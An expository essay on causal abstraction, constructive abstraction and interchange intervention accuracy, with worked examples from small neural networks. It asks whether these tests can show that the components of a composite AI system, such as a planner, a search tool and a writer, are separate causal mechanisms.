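# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as a test of whether AI services are separate mechanisms

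## Causal models, AI services and the question of what is a separate mechanism

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed system. It comes from statistics, philosophy and computer science, and researchers in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) use it to test their explanations of neural networks. In their main experiment, the interchange intervention, they run a network on one input, copy part of its internal state into a run on a different input, and check whether the output changes as the simple model predicts. Most of this work concerns single networks, but many AI products consist of several models and tools that call one another. The people who build and test these products tend to speak of the parts as separate things, but the parts may not be causally separate. Causal abstraction looks like the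 right theory for deciding whether they are, though it may not give a single answer.

### Variables, mechanisms and interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a function for each variable, called its mechanism, that determines its value from the values of the others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), Suzy throws a stone at a window. Let S be 1 if she throws and 0 if not, and let W be 1 if the window breaks and 0 if not. In a small model of the scene, S has the constant mechanism S = 1 and W has the mechanism W = S.

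W = S and S = W are the same equation in algebra, but they describe different mechanisms, and the difference shows when someone intervenes. Holding Suzy's arm keeps the window from breaking, while bolting a steel shutter over the window sets W to 0 without changing Suzy's throw.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), whose definitions have become the usual ones for work on neural networks, defines the mechanism of a variable X as a function $F_X$ of all the variables in the model. These functions determine the arrows of the causal graph. A variable Y is a parent of X if there is at least one setting z of the remaining variables, and two values y and y′ of Y, such that $F_X(z, y) \neq F_X(z, y')$. The encyclopedia's other running example, a gas grill, has the equation Flame = Gas level × Igniter. The gas level affects the flame only when the igniter is pressed, but that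 is enough to make it a parent. A run of failed attempts to change an output therefore does not establish that an arrow is missing, because the other variables may have been in settings where the change has no effect.

Interventions can be hard or soft. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Suppose the grill's knob is at high (3), the igniter is on and there is meat on the rack, so gas level and flame are both 3 and the meat comes out well done. If someone then fixes the flame at low, its equation becomes Flame = 1 and the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3 because changes travel from causes to effects, not back. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism with another function, which may still depend on the variable's parents. For example, if a clogged burner never lets the flame above medium, Flame becomes the smaller of 2 and Gas level × Igniter.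 In a system built from AI models, overwriting one message on one occasion is a hard intervention on that message, and rewriting the instructions of the model that sends it is a soft one.

Both operations presuppose modularity, the property that one can replace a single mechanism without changing the others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl builds modularity into his account of causal equations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, each equation in his models represents a distinct, "autonomous" mechanism, roughly one that an experimenter can disrupt without disrupting the others. *A Theory of Structural Determination* goes further and offers an account of such equations on which every correct model is guaranteed to be modular. If that is right, a model whose equations can only change together divides the system into the wrong mechanisms.

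The philosopher James Woodward places conditions on the intervention itself. To find out whether X causes Y, the experimenter must control X completely, set it independently of anything that affects Y by another route, and not affect Y except through X. A drug trial breaks the last condition if patients recover because they were handed a pill, whatever was in it. A tester who swaps the message between two AI models breaks it too if the swap also wipes the receiving model's memory.

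Even unlimited logs of a running system can fail to show whether one part depends on another, which is why the test requires intervention. The encyclopedia shows this with algebra, simplified here by putting in numbers and dropping the error terms. Let X be a user's request, Y a plan that one model draws up from it, and Z the answer that a second model gives. One hypothesis is Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y, so the answer depends on the plan. A rival hypothesis is Y = 2X and Z = 7X, so the answer depends only on the request. Both hypotheses predict the same plan and the same answer for every request (a request of 1 gives a plan of 2 and an answer of 7), so logs cannot distinguish them. Setting the plan to 0 while keeping the request at 1 does distinguish them, because the answer falls to 1 under the first hypothesis and remains 7 under the second.

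### Why a full description of a network is not enough

A neural network is already an unusually well documented causal model. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. On each run, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. Activations change from run to run, but weights are fixed after training. In causal terms, the activations are the values of the variables, and the weights are part of the mechanisms. Overwriting an activation is therefore a hard intervention, and editing a weight is a soft one.

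The Stanford AI Lab uses a toy network that adds three numbers to illustrate the problem. The network has three inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and a single output. Each layer is fully connected to the next, so there are seven variables and twelve weights. Even if the network always gets the sum right, its outputs don't show whether it adds the first two numbers and then the third or works some other way, because every order of addition gives the same total. A patient person could probably work out the method from twelve weights, but nobody does this with the billions of weights in a language model.

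Geiger and colleagues remark that the low-level causal facts about a network are in one sense already understood, since vectors, weights and activation functions account for everything it does. Engineers lack a higher-level description that would answer the questions people ask, such as whether the model is robust to a certain kind of input or safe to deploy. Geiger and colleagues compare the situation to cognitive science, where one can study the biochemistry of the brain or observable behaviour, and where the psychologist David Marr argued for an algorithmic level in between. Experimenters can measure and set every small variable in a network exactly, which they can't do with brains, weather or economies. They can therefore refute a wrong account of how a network works, which is seldom possible with an economy.

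### AI services

The same gap exists one level up, between a single model and a system made of several. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the most developed case for thinking about advanced AI as a collection of parts. Drexler proposed to look at what AI systems are for, which is providing services, whereas much earlier writing on the risks of advanced AI had imagined a single agent pursuing a goal of its own. A service is a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translation is a service, and so are the perception and planning that parts of a self-driving car perform for the rest of the vehicle. High-level services employ lower-level ones, and Drexler expected the resulting architectures to be "neither atomized nor monolithic". From here on, an AI service is any component that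 performs a bounded task on request, whether a model, a tool or an agent with a fixed role. A composite system is several services connected so that the output of some is input to others.

Drexler's case for the safety of such systems depends heavily on the parts being distinct. Developers can test a stable product with a specific purpose extensively before releasing it. They can set one service to propose and another to criticise. A component that computes a fixed function cannot bargain with its neighbours or change its behaviour to suit another agent's purpose. He also objects to calling a group of services one agent, because a client can choose to address one member of the group or its competitor, and a single agent would offer no such choice.

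Whether component tests can predict how a composite will behave depends partly on whether the components are separate mechanisms. Testing a component samples its function on selected inputs. If the composite contains those same functions, connected in a known way, one can predict its behaviour by feeding the output of one into the next. Suppose a checking service catches 95 of 100 planted errors when tested on drafts alone. In the product it also receives the drafting model's notes, which it tends to treat as correct. The test covered only the case in which the notes were blank, so its result is a poor guide to how the service will perform in the product. Separate mechanisms must still be tested on inputs like those the other components really send, but without separateness there is little reason to combine the test results.

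Drexler concedes that if developers train a broad system end to end, adjusting all of it at once towards a final result, it might be impossible to identify, separate or test the functions of its components. He thinks this is unlikely to become the general pattern, because developers build structure by combining parts that already work and because complex tasks have a natural structure of their own. He also warns that coupled services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he sees no sharp boundary between agents and non-agents. His 2019 arguments concern how engineers will probably work, and they are not evidence that the components of any given product are separate. Since then it has become common for one language model to serve as planner, writer and critic under different instructions, so services with different names may run on the same weights.

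The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon considered an older form of the question in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. If temperatures start out uneven, after a few hours the cubicles within each room are nearly the same temperature but the rooms still differ, so one thermometer per room is enough from then on. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable: in the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. The division into parts depends on a threshold, ε, below which an interaction counts as weak. If ε is just under the strength of a covalent bond, the parts of matter are molecules. Simon admits that where to stop dividing is "somewhat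 arbitrary" in most natural systems. His criterion also differs from Pearl's. Two services that constantly exchange messages interact strongly, so they belong together by Simon's measure, but an engineer may be able to replace either without changing the other.

### Three descriptions of one system

Consider a composite of three services. A planner turns a user's request Q into a plan P, a search tool turns the plan into a set of passages R, and a writer produces an answer A from the request and the passages:

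$$P = f(Q), \qquad R = g(P), \qquad A = h(Q, R).$$

A language model's output is usually partly random, which this notation can represent by including the random seed in Q. If the services exchange messages, each message gets its own variable.

At the level of services, there are three mechanisms. An engineer could also describe the same system neuron by neuron, with a variable for every activation in the two models and every intermediate value in the search program, which would give at least millions of mechanisms. A customer who sees only requests and answers would describe it with one, A = h(Q, g(f(Q))). All three descriptions can be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even direct causation is relative to the choice of variables, since adding a variable can reveal a step in what had looked like a single link. Because a causal model has one mechanism per variable by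 definition, the number of mechanisms reflects little more than how finely someone chose to divide the system.

The three descriptions' predictions about interventions are more informative. The neuron-by-neuron description is modular almost automatically, because software lets an experimenter overwrite any activation and leave the rest of the computation as it was. This is true of every network, so it cannot show that the planner and the writer are separate. The one-mechanism description leaves out the interior, so it cannot be wrong about it. The description by services could be false, because it implies that replacing the plan changes the answer only through the passages that the new plan retrieves. If the writer can also read the planner's scratch notes, an experimenter who replaces the plan but leaves the old notes in place may well get an answer that the three equations do not predict.

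Descriptions of the same system at different levels can both be correct. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) discuss actor-critic algorithms, a standard design with two components. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the true reward accurately. Neither component maximises the reward, but the pair behaves like a single agent that does, and Jørgensen and colleagues argue that the one-agent model is a valid abstraction of the two-agent model. They also mention a more radical position, that if individual minds are themselves made of smaller agents, no level is privileged as the place to look for agency.

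We can describe a system of AI services in terms of its neurons, its services or the whole system, and each description may show different mechanisms. Which one shows the separate mechanisms, and could an experiment decide between them? To answer this, we need an exact statement of when a coarse causal model is true of a finer one. The relation called constructive abstraction provides it.

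## How a simple causal model is matched to a detailed one

A simple causal model fits a detailed one when both predict the same effects of interventions. Their predictions can differ even if each simple variable is an obvious summary of detailed ones. For example, doctors used to regard total cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease. But when researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered it, more cholesterol seemed to increase heart disease in some trials and reduce it in others. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) attribute this conflict to the fact that total cholesterol combines LDL, which raises the risk, with HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so "raise total cholesterol" does not describe a single intervention.

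Other summaries work well. An engineer can predict what heating a litre of gas will do from its temperature and pressure alone, even though the gas contains about 10²² molecules. Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a definition to separate such cases from the cholesterol case, and the definitions that researchers now use for neural networks derive from it.

### Exact transformation

Their definition relates a detailed model to a simple one with two translations. The first, τ (tau), turns any complete state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, for instance by adding up two cholesterol levels. The second, ω (omega), turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one. Each model has a list of the interventions it covers. The simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every intervention on the detailed list, intervening in the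 detailed model and translating the outcome with τ gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention with ω and carrying it out in the simple model.

The translation ω must meet two conditions. First, every intervention on the simple model's list must have at least one detailed counterpart, so that the simple model covers only actions that someone could perform. Second, ω must preserve order, meaning that if one detailed intervention extends another by fixing further variables, its translation must also extend the other's translation. A simple model that keeps only the sum of two numbers, the first of which is normally 1, illustrates why the second condition is needed. Setting the second number to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting the first number to 0 as well makes the sum 0. In the detailed model, the second step leaves the first step in place, but in the simple model the experimenter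 would have to undo "sum = 1" to set "sum = 0".

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that causes and effects can safely be replaced by their averages in certain linear systems. Suppose two causes produce two effects, with Z₁ = W₁ + 3W₂ and Z₂ = 2W₁. Each cause adds three times its value to the sum of the effects, so the average effect is three times the average cause, regardless of how the total is split between the causes. If W₂ instead added four times its value, the same average cause could produce different average effects, as with cholesterol.

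Even in the safe case, whether the match is exact depends on the list of interventions. It is exact if experimenters always set both causes at once or both effects at once. If they may also set W₁ alone, the match is no longer exact, because the average cause still varies with W₂ and the simple model has no intervention that only partly fixes an average. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that in all their examples, a longer list of interventions would make the transformation inexact.

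### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that exact transformation is too permissive, since it can relate models that differ in ways most people would consider important. For example, two models can give the same probabilities but differ in what causes the output. Suppose an AI service receives a bit X and tosses a fair coin U. In one model it outputs 1 exactly when X and U differ, and in another it ignores X and outputs U. Both models output 1 half of the time, whatever the value of X. But in the first model, changing X while U stays the same always changes the output. With language models, an experimenter can expose such a difference by holding the random seed fixed and changing only X.

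The other loophole is that the modeller chooses ω separately from τ, and a convenient choice can mask differences between the interventions the two models allow. Beckers and Halpern close the loopholes in stages. Their *uniform transformation* compares deterministic models, so a well-chosen distribution cannot hide a difference between them. In *abstraction*, τ determines ω. *Strong abstraction* covers all potential interventions, not only those on a list. The strictest notion, *constructive abstraction*, is the special case in which τ sorts the detailed model's variables into separate groups and turns each group into one variable of the simple model.

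They illustrate the role of the interventions with a vote. There are 99 voters in three groups of 33, and the campaign for a proposition can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. Members of the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The simple model replaces the votes of each group with a total and the final count with the name of the winning side. This is an exact transformation as long as the advertisements are the only thing anyone can change. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no counterpart in the simple model, because it only rules out a total of zero for the group, and the simple model can either fix a group's total or leave it alone. Forcing all 33 votes in the group does have a counterpart, because it fixes the total.

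Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful of their notions in practice. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), which recasts the field in more abstract mathematics, calls it perhaps the paradigmatic notion and says it is particularly useful for AI models.

### The consistency equation

Geiger and colleagues leave probability out, because they are interested in neural networks, which they treat as deterministic. In the version they published in 2025, exact transformation becomes one equation:

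$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(M^{*}_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

Here M is the detailed model and M* the simple one. I is an intervention on the detailed model, and M with the subscript I is that model after the intervention. "Solve" stands for the set of all complete assignments of values that satisfy the model's equations. In a system without feedback loops there is exactly one such assignment, which amounts to a full record of the run. On the left, then, someone intervenes in the detailed system, runs it and translates the record with τ. On the right, someone translates the intervention with ω and runs the simple model. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω covers, and one failure is enough to refute the match. (Graded versions, such as the one in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), measure how far apart the two sides are.)

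Some translations lose no information. If τ is bijective, so that every state of the detailed model corresponds to exactly one state of the simple model and the reverse, anyone can build the second model mechanically from the first. For each new variable X*, the mechanism is

$$F_{X^{*}}(v^{*}) = \mathrm{Proj}_{X^{*}}\Big(\tau\big(F_V(\tau^{-1}(v^{*}))\big)\Big)$$

The new mechanism for X* translates the new values v* back into old ones, applies all the old mechanisms F_V, translates the result forward again and takes the value of X* from it (the "Proj" step). Geiger and colleagues call the resulting model a bijective translation and prove that it is always an exact transformation. To fix a new variable, an experimenter translates the state of the system forward, overwrites that variable's value and translates back. In the proof, the forward and backward translations cancel, which makes the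 two sides of the consistency equation equal.

Their example is a small circuit that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs, X₁ and X₂, are 1. Between input and output are two neurons, Y₁ and Y₂, that carry the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$Y_1 = 0.94\,X_1 + 0.34\,X_2, \qquad Y_2 = -0.34\,X_1 + 0.94\,X_2$$

Each neuron mixes both inputs, so neither represents X₁ or X₂ alone. Rotating the pair back by 20 degrees gives two new variables that equal X₁ and X₂. On the input (1, 1), the neurons' values are 1.28 and 0.60. To set the first new variable to 0 and leave the second at 1, the experimenter must change the neurons to 0.34 and 0.94, and the output drops to 0. A hard intervention on a single neuron can't change one of the new variables without changing the other. Geiger and colleagues therefore extend interventions to include any operation that computes new mechanisms from the old ones.

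The theorem covers every invertible re-coding, including unhelpful ones. Suppose one service outputs a number A and another outputs a number B. The variables A + B and A − B describe the same system just as exactly, since A and B can easily be recovered from them. But neither variable belongs to a single service, and setting the sum without changing the difference means changing both services' outputs together. Exactness therefore cannot justify drawing the boundary between mechanisms where the engineers drew it. Constructive abstraction is stricter because it does not allow variables that combine different groups in this way.

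### Alignments and constructive abstraction

The detailed model is called low-level and the simple one high-level. An alignment assigns each high-level variable a non-empty block of low-level variables, and the blocks may not overlap. Low-level variables that correspond to nothing in the high-level model go into a leftover block, which may be empty. Each high-level variable also has a translation rule, π, that converts the values in its block into a value of that variable. The rule must be able to produce every value the variable can take. Beckers and Halpern require the rule to be defined for all the values a block could have, but Geiger and colleagues let it be undefined for some, which is convenient for networks in which many patterns of activation never occur on any input.

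The alignment determines both translations. The map τ translates a complete state by applying all the rules and ignoring the leftover block. The map ω translates an intervention by applying the same rules to the values the experimenter sets, but it covers only interventions that set whole blocks other than the leftover block. Under a given alignment, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the low-level one if the consistency equation holds for every intervention that ω covers.

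In the composite system with a planner, a search tool and a writer, the high-level variables are the request Q, the plan P, the passages R and the answer A. A natural alignment matches P to the low-level variables that hold the text of the finished plan, and matches Q, R and A to the variables that hold their text. All the activations inside the planner and the writer, and the intermediate steps of the search program, go into the leftover block. Replacing the whole plan is then an intervention on P. Overwriting a few activations halfway through the planner does not correspond to any intervention on the high-level variables, so the high-level model cannot be used to predict its effect.

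### Three operations that make up every alignment

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Each operation discards or hides something different.

Dropping variables, or marginalization, removes the leftover block and connects the causes of each dropped variable directly to its effects. This can reassign part of one mechanism's computation to another. Suppose the planner also derives scratch notes N from the request, and the writer reads them, so that A = h(Q, R, N). If N goes into the leftover block, the equation becomes A = h(Q, R, n(Q)), where n is the function by which the planner produces its notes. The four-variable high-level model is still correct, but the mechanism for A now includes part of the planner's work, so a successful match would not show that the writer by itself is the mechanism behind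 the answer.

Merging replaces a block of variables with a single variable whose value is the list of all the old values. This preserves all the information about the values, but any division inside the block disappears from the model. The new variable has the causes and effects of the whole block, which can create a loop. For example, if the plan and the answer are merged but the passages are kept separate, the passages depend on the merged variable and the merged variable depends on the passages.

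Merging values treats several values of one variable as the same. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It is misleading to say that a crimson target caused the bird to peck, because this suggests that a scarlet one would not have. A model with the values "red" and "not red" describes the bird's behavior better than one that lists every shade.

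Only this third operation can go wrong the way total cholesterol did. Researchers commonly merge different levels of a treatment, which *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) says is safe as long as the merged levels lead to the same outcomes. Merging crimson with scarlet meets this condition, but merging different combinations of LDL and HDL that have the same total does not.

If the condition fails badly enough, no high-level model fits the alignment. An earlier version of the paper by Geiger and colleagues describes constructive translation, a procedure for building a high-level model from an alignment, and gives a small example where it fails. The published version omits both. The low-level model in the example has two variables, X and Y. X is 0 unless an intervention sets it to 1, and Y = X + 2. The alignment puts each variable in its own block. X maps to the high-level variable Z, which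 is True whether X is 0 or 1. Y maps to W, which is True if Y is 2 and False if Y is 3.

The recipe accepts a value of W as compatible with the rest of the high-level state if some low-level state consistent with Z would give Y a value that corresponds to it. Z is True whether X is 0, which makes W True, or 1, which makes W False. Both values of W are therefore accepted, and the mechanism for W reduces to W = W. That equation has two solutions, but the low-level model has only one, X = 0 and Y = 2, so the two sides of the consistency equation differ.

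The problem is the alignment, which merges two values of X that have different effects. Setting X to 0 and setting X to 1 both translate into setting Z to True, but the first makes W True and the second makes W False. No high-level model can give both results for the same intervention, so a better recipe would not have helped.

### Two models of a network that finds the larger number

A wrong merge can be much harder to notice than this, as a network from the same paper shows. It takes two positive numbers and outputs the larger. It uses ReLU, a standard function in neural networks that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. There are three neurons between the inputs and the output:

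$$Y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = x_1 + x_2$$

$$Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3)$$

At most one of Y₁ and Y₂ is above 0, and that one equals the distance between the inputs. The network adds this distance to the sum of the inputs and halves the result, which always gives the larger input. For inputs of 1 and 5, the three neurons have the values 0, 4 and 6, and the output is 5.

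The first two steps in simplifying the network are harmless. Dropping Y₃ connects the inputs directly to the output, so that Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + x₁ + x₂). Merging Y₁ and Y₂ gives one variable whose value is a pair of numbers. The remaining step is to merge some of this variable's values, and at least two ways of doing so look reasonable.

The distance model replaces the pair with its sum, D = Y₁ + Y₂. Its mechanisms are D = |x₁ − x₂| and Z = ½(D + x₁ + x₂). The flag model replaces the pair with a flag F that is 1 if the first input is larger and 0 otherwise. Its output is x₁ when F is 1 and x₂ when F is 0. Most people would probably explain finding a maximum this way. Both models give the right output for every pair of inputs, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

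If we keep the inputs at 1 and 5 but overwrite Y₁ and Y₂ with 3 and 0, the values they would have if the inputs were 4 and 1, Y₃ is still 6, so the network outputs ½(3 + 0 + 6) = 4.5. In the distance model, the same intervention sets D to 3, and the output is also 4.5. In the flag model, it sets the flag to 1, and the output is x₁, which is 1. The table shows some other interventions at the same inputs.

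| Values written into (Y₁, Y₂) | Network | Distance model | Flag model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (3, 0) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| (1, −5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The distance model is right in every row, and it would be right for any other pair of values and any inputs, because the network's output depends on Y₁ and Y₂ only through their sum. It is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network. The flag model is not, and no change to its output formula would make it one. Writing in (3, 0) and writing in (2, 0) both set the flag to 1 and leave the inputs unchanged, but the network outputs 4.5 in the first case and 4 in the second, so no function of the inputs and the flag can match both outputs.

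Geiger and colleagues nevertheless present the flag model as a constructive abstraction. Under their own definition it fails, since ω covers every intervention that sets a whole block, and (3, 0) is one. (Their printed rule also needs a small repair. It sets the flag to 1 when Y₁ ≥ 0, which is always true of a ReLU neuron. The rule has to be Y₁ > 0, with the flag at 0 when the inputs are equal.)

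The flag model does hold for every intervention that leaves Y₁ and Y₂ alone, such as setting the inputs. When an experimenter does overwrite the two neurons, it holds only if the values y₁ and y₂ that they write in meet a condition:

$$y_1 + y_2 = \begin{cases} x_1 - x_2 & \text{if the flag is } 1 \\ x_2 - x_1 & \text{if the flag is } 0 \end{cases}$$

Of the pairs of values that the two neurons produce together in ordinary runs, only the pair already there meets the condition. So when the two neurons' values are copied from another run, the flag model predicts the result correctly only if the copying changes nothing. To switch the flag from 0 to 1 at inputs of 1 and 5 and get the predicted output, the experimenter has to set the neurons to values such as (1, −5), which they never produce on their own because a ReLU neuron's output is never negative.

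Under the definition of Rubenstein and colleagues, a modeller could make the flag model an exact transformation by removing interventions on Y₁ and Y₂ from the list of allowed interventions. The model would then qualify only because nobody had tested the part that describes the network's interior. Anyone describing a composite system could do the same by not intervening on the messages between its services.

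Ruling out the flag model still leaves other correct models besides the distance model. Dropping all three neurons gives a model with two inputs and Z = max(x₁, x₂), which is also a constructive abstraction. So is the model that keeps Y₁ and Y₂ as separate variables. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. Constructive abstraction allows fewer models, but it doesn't provide a criterion for choosing among them either.

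## The interchange intervention and its accuracy score, step by step

To check whether a high-level model is a constructive abstraction of a network, an experimenter has to set whole blocks of neurons and know which high-level value each setting represents. This is manageable with two neurons, but with a few hundred, nobody knows in advance which activation patterns represent which values. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by setting the neurons to the values they take when the network runs on a second input.

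### A single swap

Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with the network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, holds this subtotal S in one of its three hidden neurons, and then adds the third. The test has five steps.

1. Choose a base input, (1, 3, 5), and a source input, (4, 5, 6).
2. Run the network on the source and record the value of the neuron that supposedly holds S.
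3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite that neuron with the recorded value and let the rest of the run continue from there.
4. Do the same in the high-level model. On the source, S is 9. With S set to 9 and the third number still 5, the model outputs 14.
5. Compare the two outputs. If the network also gives 14, the swap matches.

The network normally gives 9 on the base and 15 on the source, so neither input produces 14 by itself. Swapping the roles of the two inputs changes the model's prediction to 4 + 6 = 10.

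The experimenter never has to say what the recorded activation means. Whatever pattern the block shows on the source stands for the value that the high-level variable has on the same source, and Geiger and colleagues construct the translation rule π in exactly this way. The construction fails if the network produces the same pattern on two inputs for which the high-level variable has different values, because π would have to map one pattern to two values. The abstraction then does not hold under that alignment.

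Swaps also leave some interventions untested, such as (1, −5) in the network that finds the larger number, because they only write in values the block takes on some input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* calls the resulting weaker relation interchange abstraction. But a swap can combine values that never occur together on an ordinary run, so it can reveal things that testing on more inputs cannot.

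### Where the test came from

Researchers used the test before they had a theory for it. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied BERT, a Google language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "He is not climbing an elm" follows from "He is not climbing a tree". A simple algorithm for the task first works out which of the two words is more general, then reverses the verdict if the sentence contains "not". If BERT stores the relation between the words at some location, copying the state there from a "pug"/"dog" example into the "tree"/"elm" example should change the verdict, because the copied state represents the second word as the more general one.

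They picked the most promising of 36 locations and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. They found four groups of examples, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, within which every swap matched the algorithm, though BERT did not follow the algorithm across all the examples. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would be below 10⁻⁸. They described the method as "not yet formally grounded".

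*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) grounded swaps in constructive abstraction. It also compared swaps with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information off a network's activations. In a BERT model trained on sentences with several quantifiers, probes could read off the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps showed that the model used this information at only a few of them. Similarly, a message between AI services may contain a fact that the receiving service does not use.

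### Interchange intervention accuracy

One swap gives a yes or a no. To summarise many, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, proposed interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, which is the share of swaps that match. For a high-level variable X and a set of n possible inputs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b}\sum_{s}\mathbb{1}\big[H_{X\leftarrow s}(b) = L_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

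H with its subscript is the high-level model's output on base b when X is set to the value it has on source s. L is the network's output on b, translated into high-level terms, when the neurons aligned with X are set to the values they have on s. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If there are too many pairs to test, researchers test a random sample. The later definition by Geiger and colleagues allows any probability distribution over swaps, so a score means little unless we know how the experimenter chose the inputs.

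When the source is the same as the base, the swap overwrites each neuron with the value it already has. Both models then simply run on b, and the average over these cases is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\mathbb{1}\big[H(b) = L(b)\big]$$

which is ordinary accuracy, with the high-level model's outputs as the answer key. Of the n² terms in IIA, n are an ordinary test of this kind, and the other n² − n ask what happens when the system's interior comes from a different run.

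A system can pass all of the former and fail many of the latter. The same paper has a tiny example, a network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are 1:

$$Y_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad Y_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

The output is true if Y₁ + Y₂ is greater than 1. The sums for the four possible inputs are 0, 0.5, 0.55 and 1.05, so the network is always right. According to the high-level model, Y₁ carries the first input and Y₂ the second. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), copying Y₁ from the source into the base run gives the model a 1 from each run, so it predicts "true". But the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false".

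There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two neurons, which makes 32 swaps. Six of them fail, giving an IIA of 26/32, or 81.25%. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the model predicts "true" after only eight of the swaps, and all six failures are among those eight. No swap turns a "false" into a "true". A single training step on one failed swap corrected the weights so that all 32 matched.

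This is a reason to look separately at what the earlier 2021 paper calls impactful swaps, which change the high-level model's output from the one it normally gives for the base. Eight of the swaps here are impactful, and the network gets four of them right. On the other swaps, swapping a neuron that has no effect would also produce a match, as long as the network's ordinary output is correct.

The score depends heavily on which variable the experimenter swaps. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports swaps in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It compares three versions of GPT-2: the unmodified model, a comparison version with a frozen circuit, and a version whose training concentrated the behaviour in fewer components. In the published explanation of how GPT-2 finds "Mary", one set of components moves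 the name to the output, and an earlier set steers those components away from the repeated name. Swaps at the later set score 0.995, 0.985 and 0.995 in the three versions, while swaps at the earlier set score 0.645, 0.735 and 0.930. The high scores at the later set are unsurprising, because a swap just before the output nearly amounts to swapping the answer itself.

IIA also uses only the high-level model's output under the swap, not its variables, mechanisms or causal graph, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out. Someone must also decide when two outputs agree, which *PLOT* (2026) treats as task-specific. This is easy when the output is the sum of three numbers. For a service that writes paragraphs, the tester needs a rule for deciding whether two differently worded answers are the same, and a lenient rule will raise the score.

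### Several sources, and swaps inside swaps

An experimenter can copy different parts of the system from different sources in the same run, which is sometimes necessary because swapping one variable at a time can miss a false model. Suppose three services each answer the same yes-or-no question, and a fourth reports the majority answer. In ordinary runs all three agree, so copying one service's answer from another request never changes the report, because the other two still form a majority. A false model in which the report comes straight from the request, and the three answers have no effect, therefore passes every swap of a single answer. Copying two answers from a request with the opposite answer changes the report and refutes the model.

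In a recursive swap, the recorded value comes from a run that itself contained a swap. This lets an experimenter isolate one route through a system. Suppose we want to know whether the plan in the composite of a planner, a search tool and a writer affects the answer only through the passages. We first run the base request with a plan copied from a source request and record the passages that come back. We then run the base request again with its own plan, but replace its passages with the recorded ones. The answer now reflects the copied plan's effect only through the passages. If an ordinary swap of the plan gives a different answer with the same random seed, the plan must also reach the writer by another route. Interpretability researchers call this path patching, and Geiger and colleagues show that it is a special case of the recursive swap.

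### Comparing two comparisons

Exhaustive testing is possible on a task called hierarchical equality, which Geiger and colleagues use as their main worked example. The input is four objects, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and "false" if only one pair is equal:

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$$

The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. Y₁ records whether the first two objects are equal, Y₂ does the same for the last two, and the output Z records whether Y₁ and Y₂ agree.

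They built a network by hand to work this way. It represents each object by two numbers, but one is enough to follow the idea, say 1 for a triangle, 2 for a square and 4 for a pentagon. One block of neurons in the first hidden layer gives the distance p between the first two objects, and another block gives the distance q between the last two. The later layers combine them into

$$D = |p - q| - (1-\varepsilon)(p+q) = \varepsilon(p+q) - 2\min(p,q)$$

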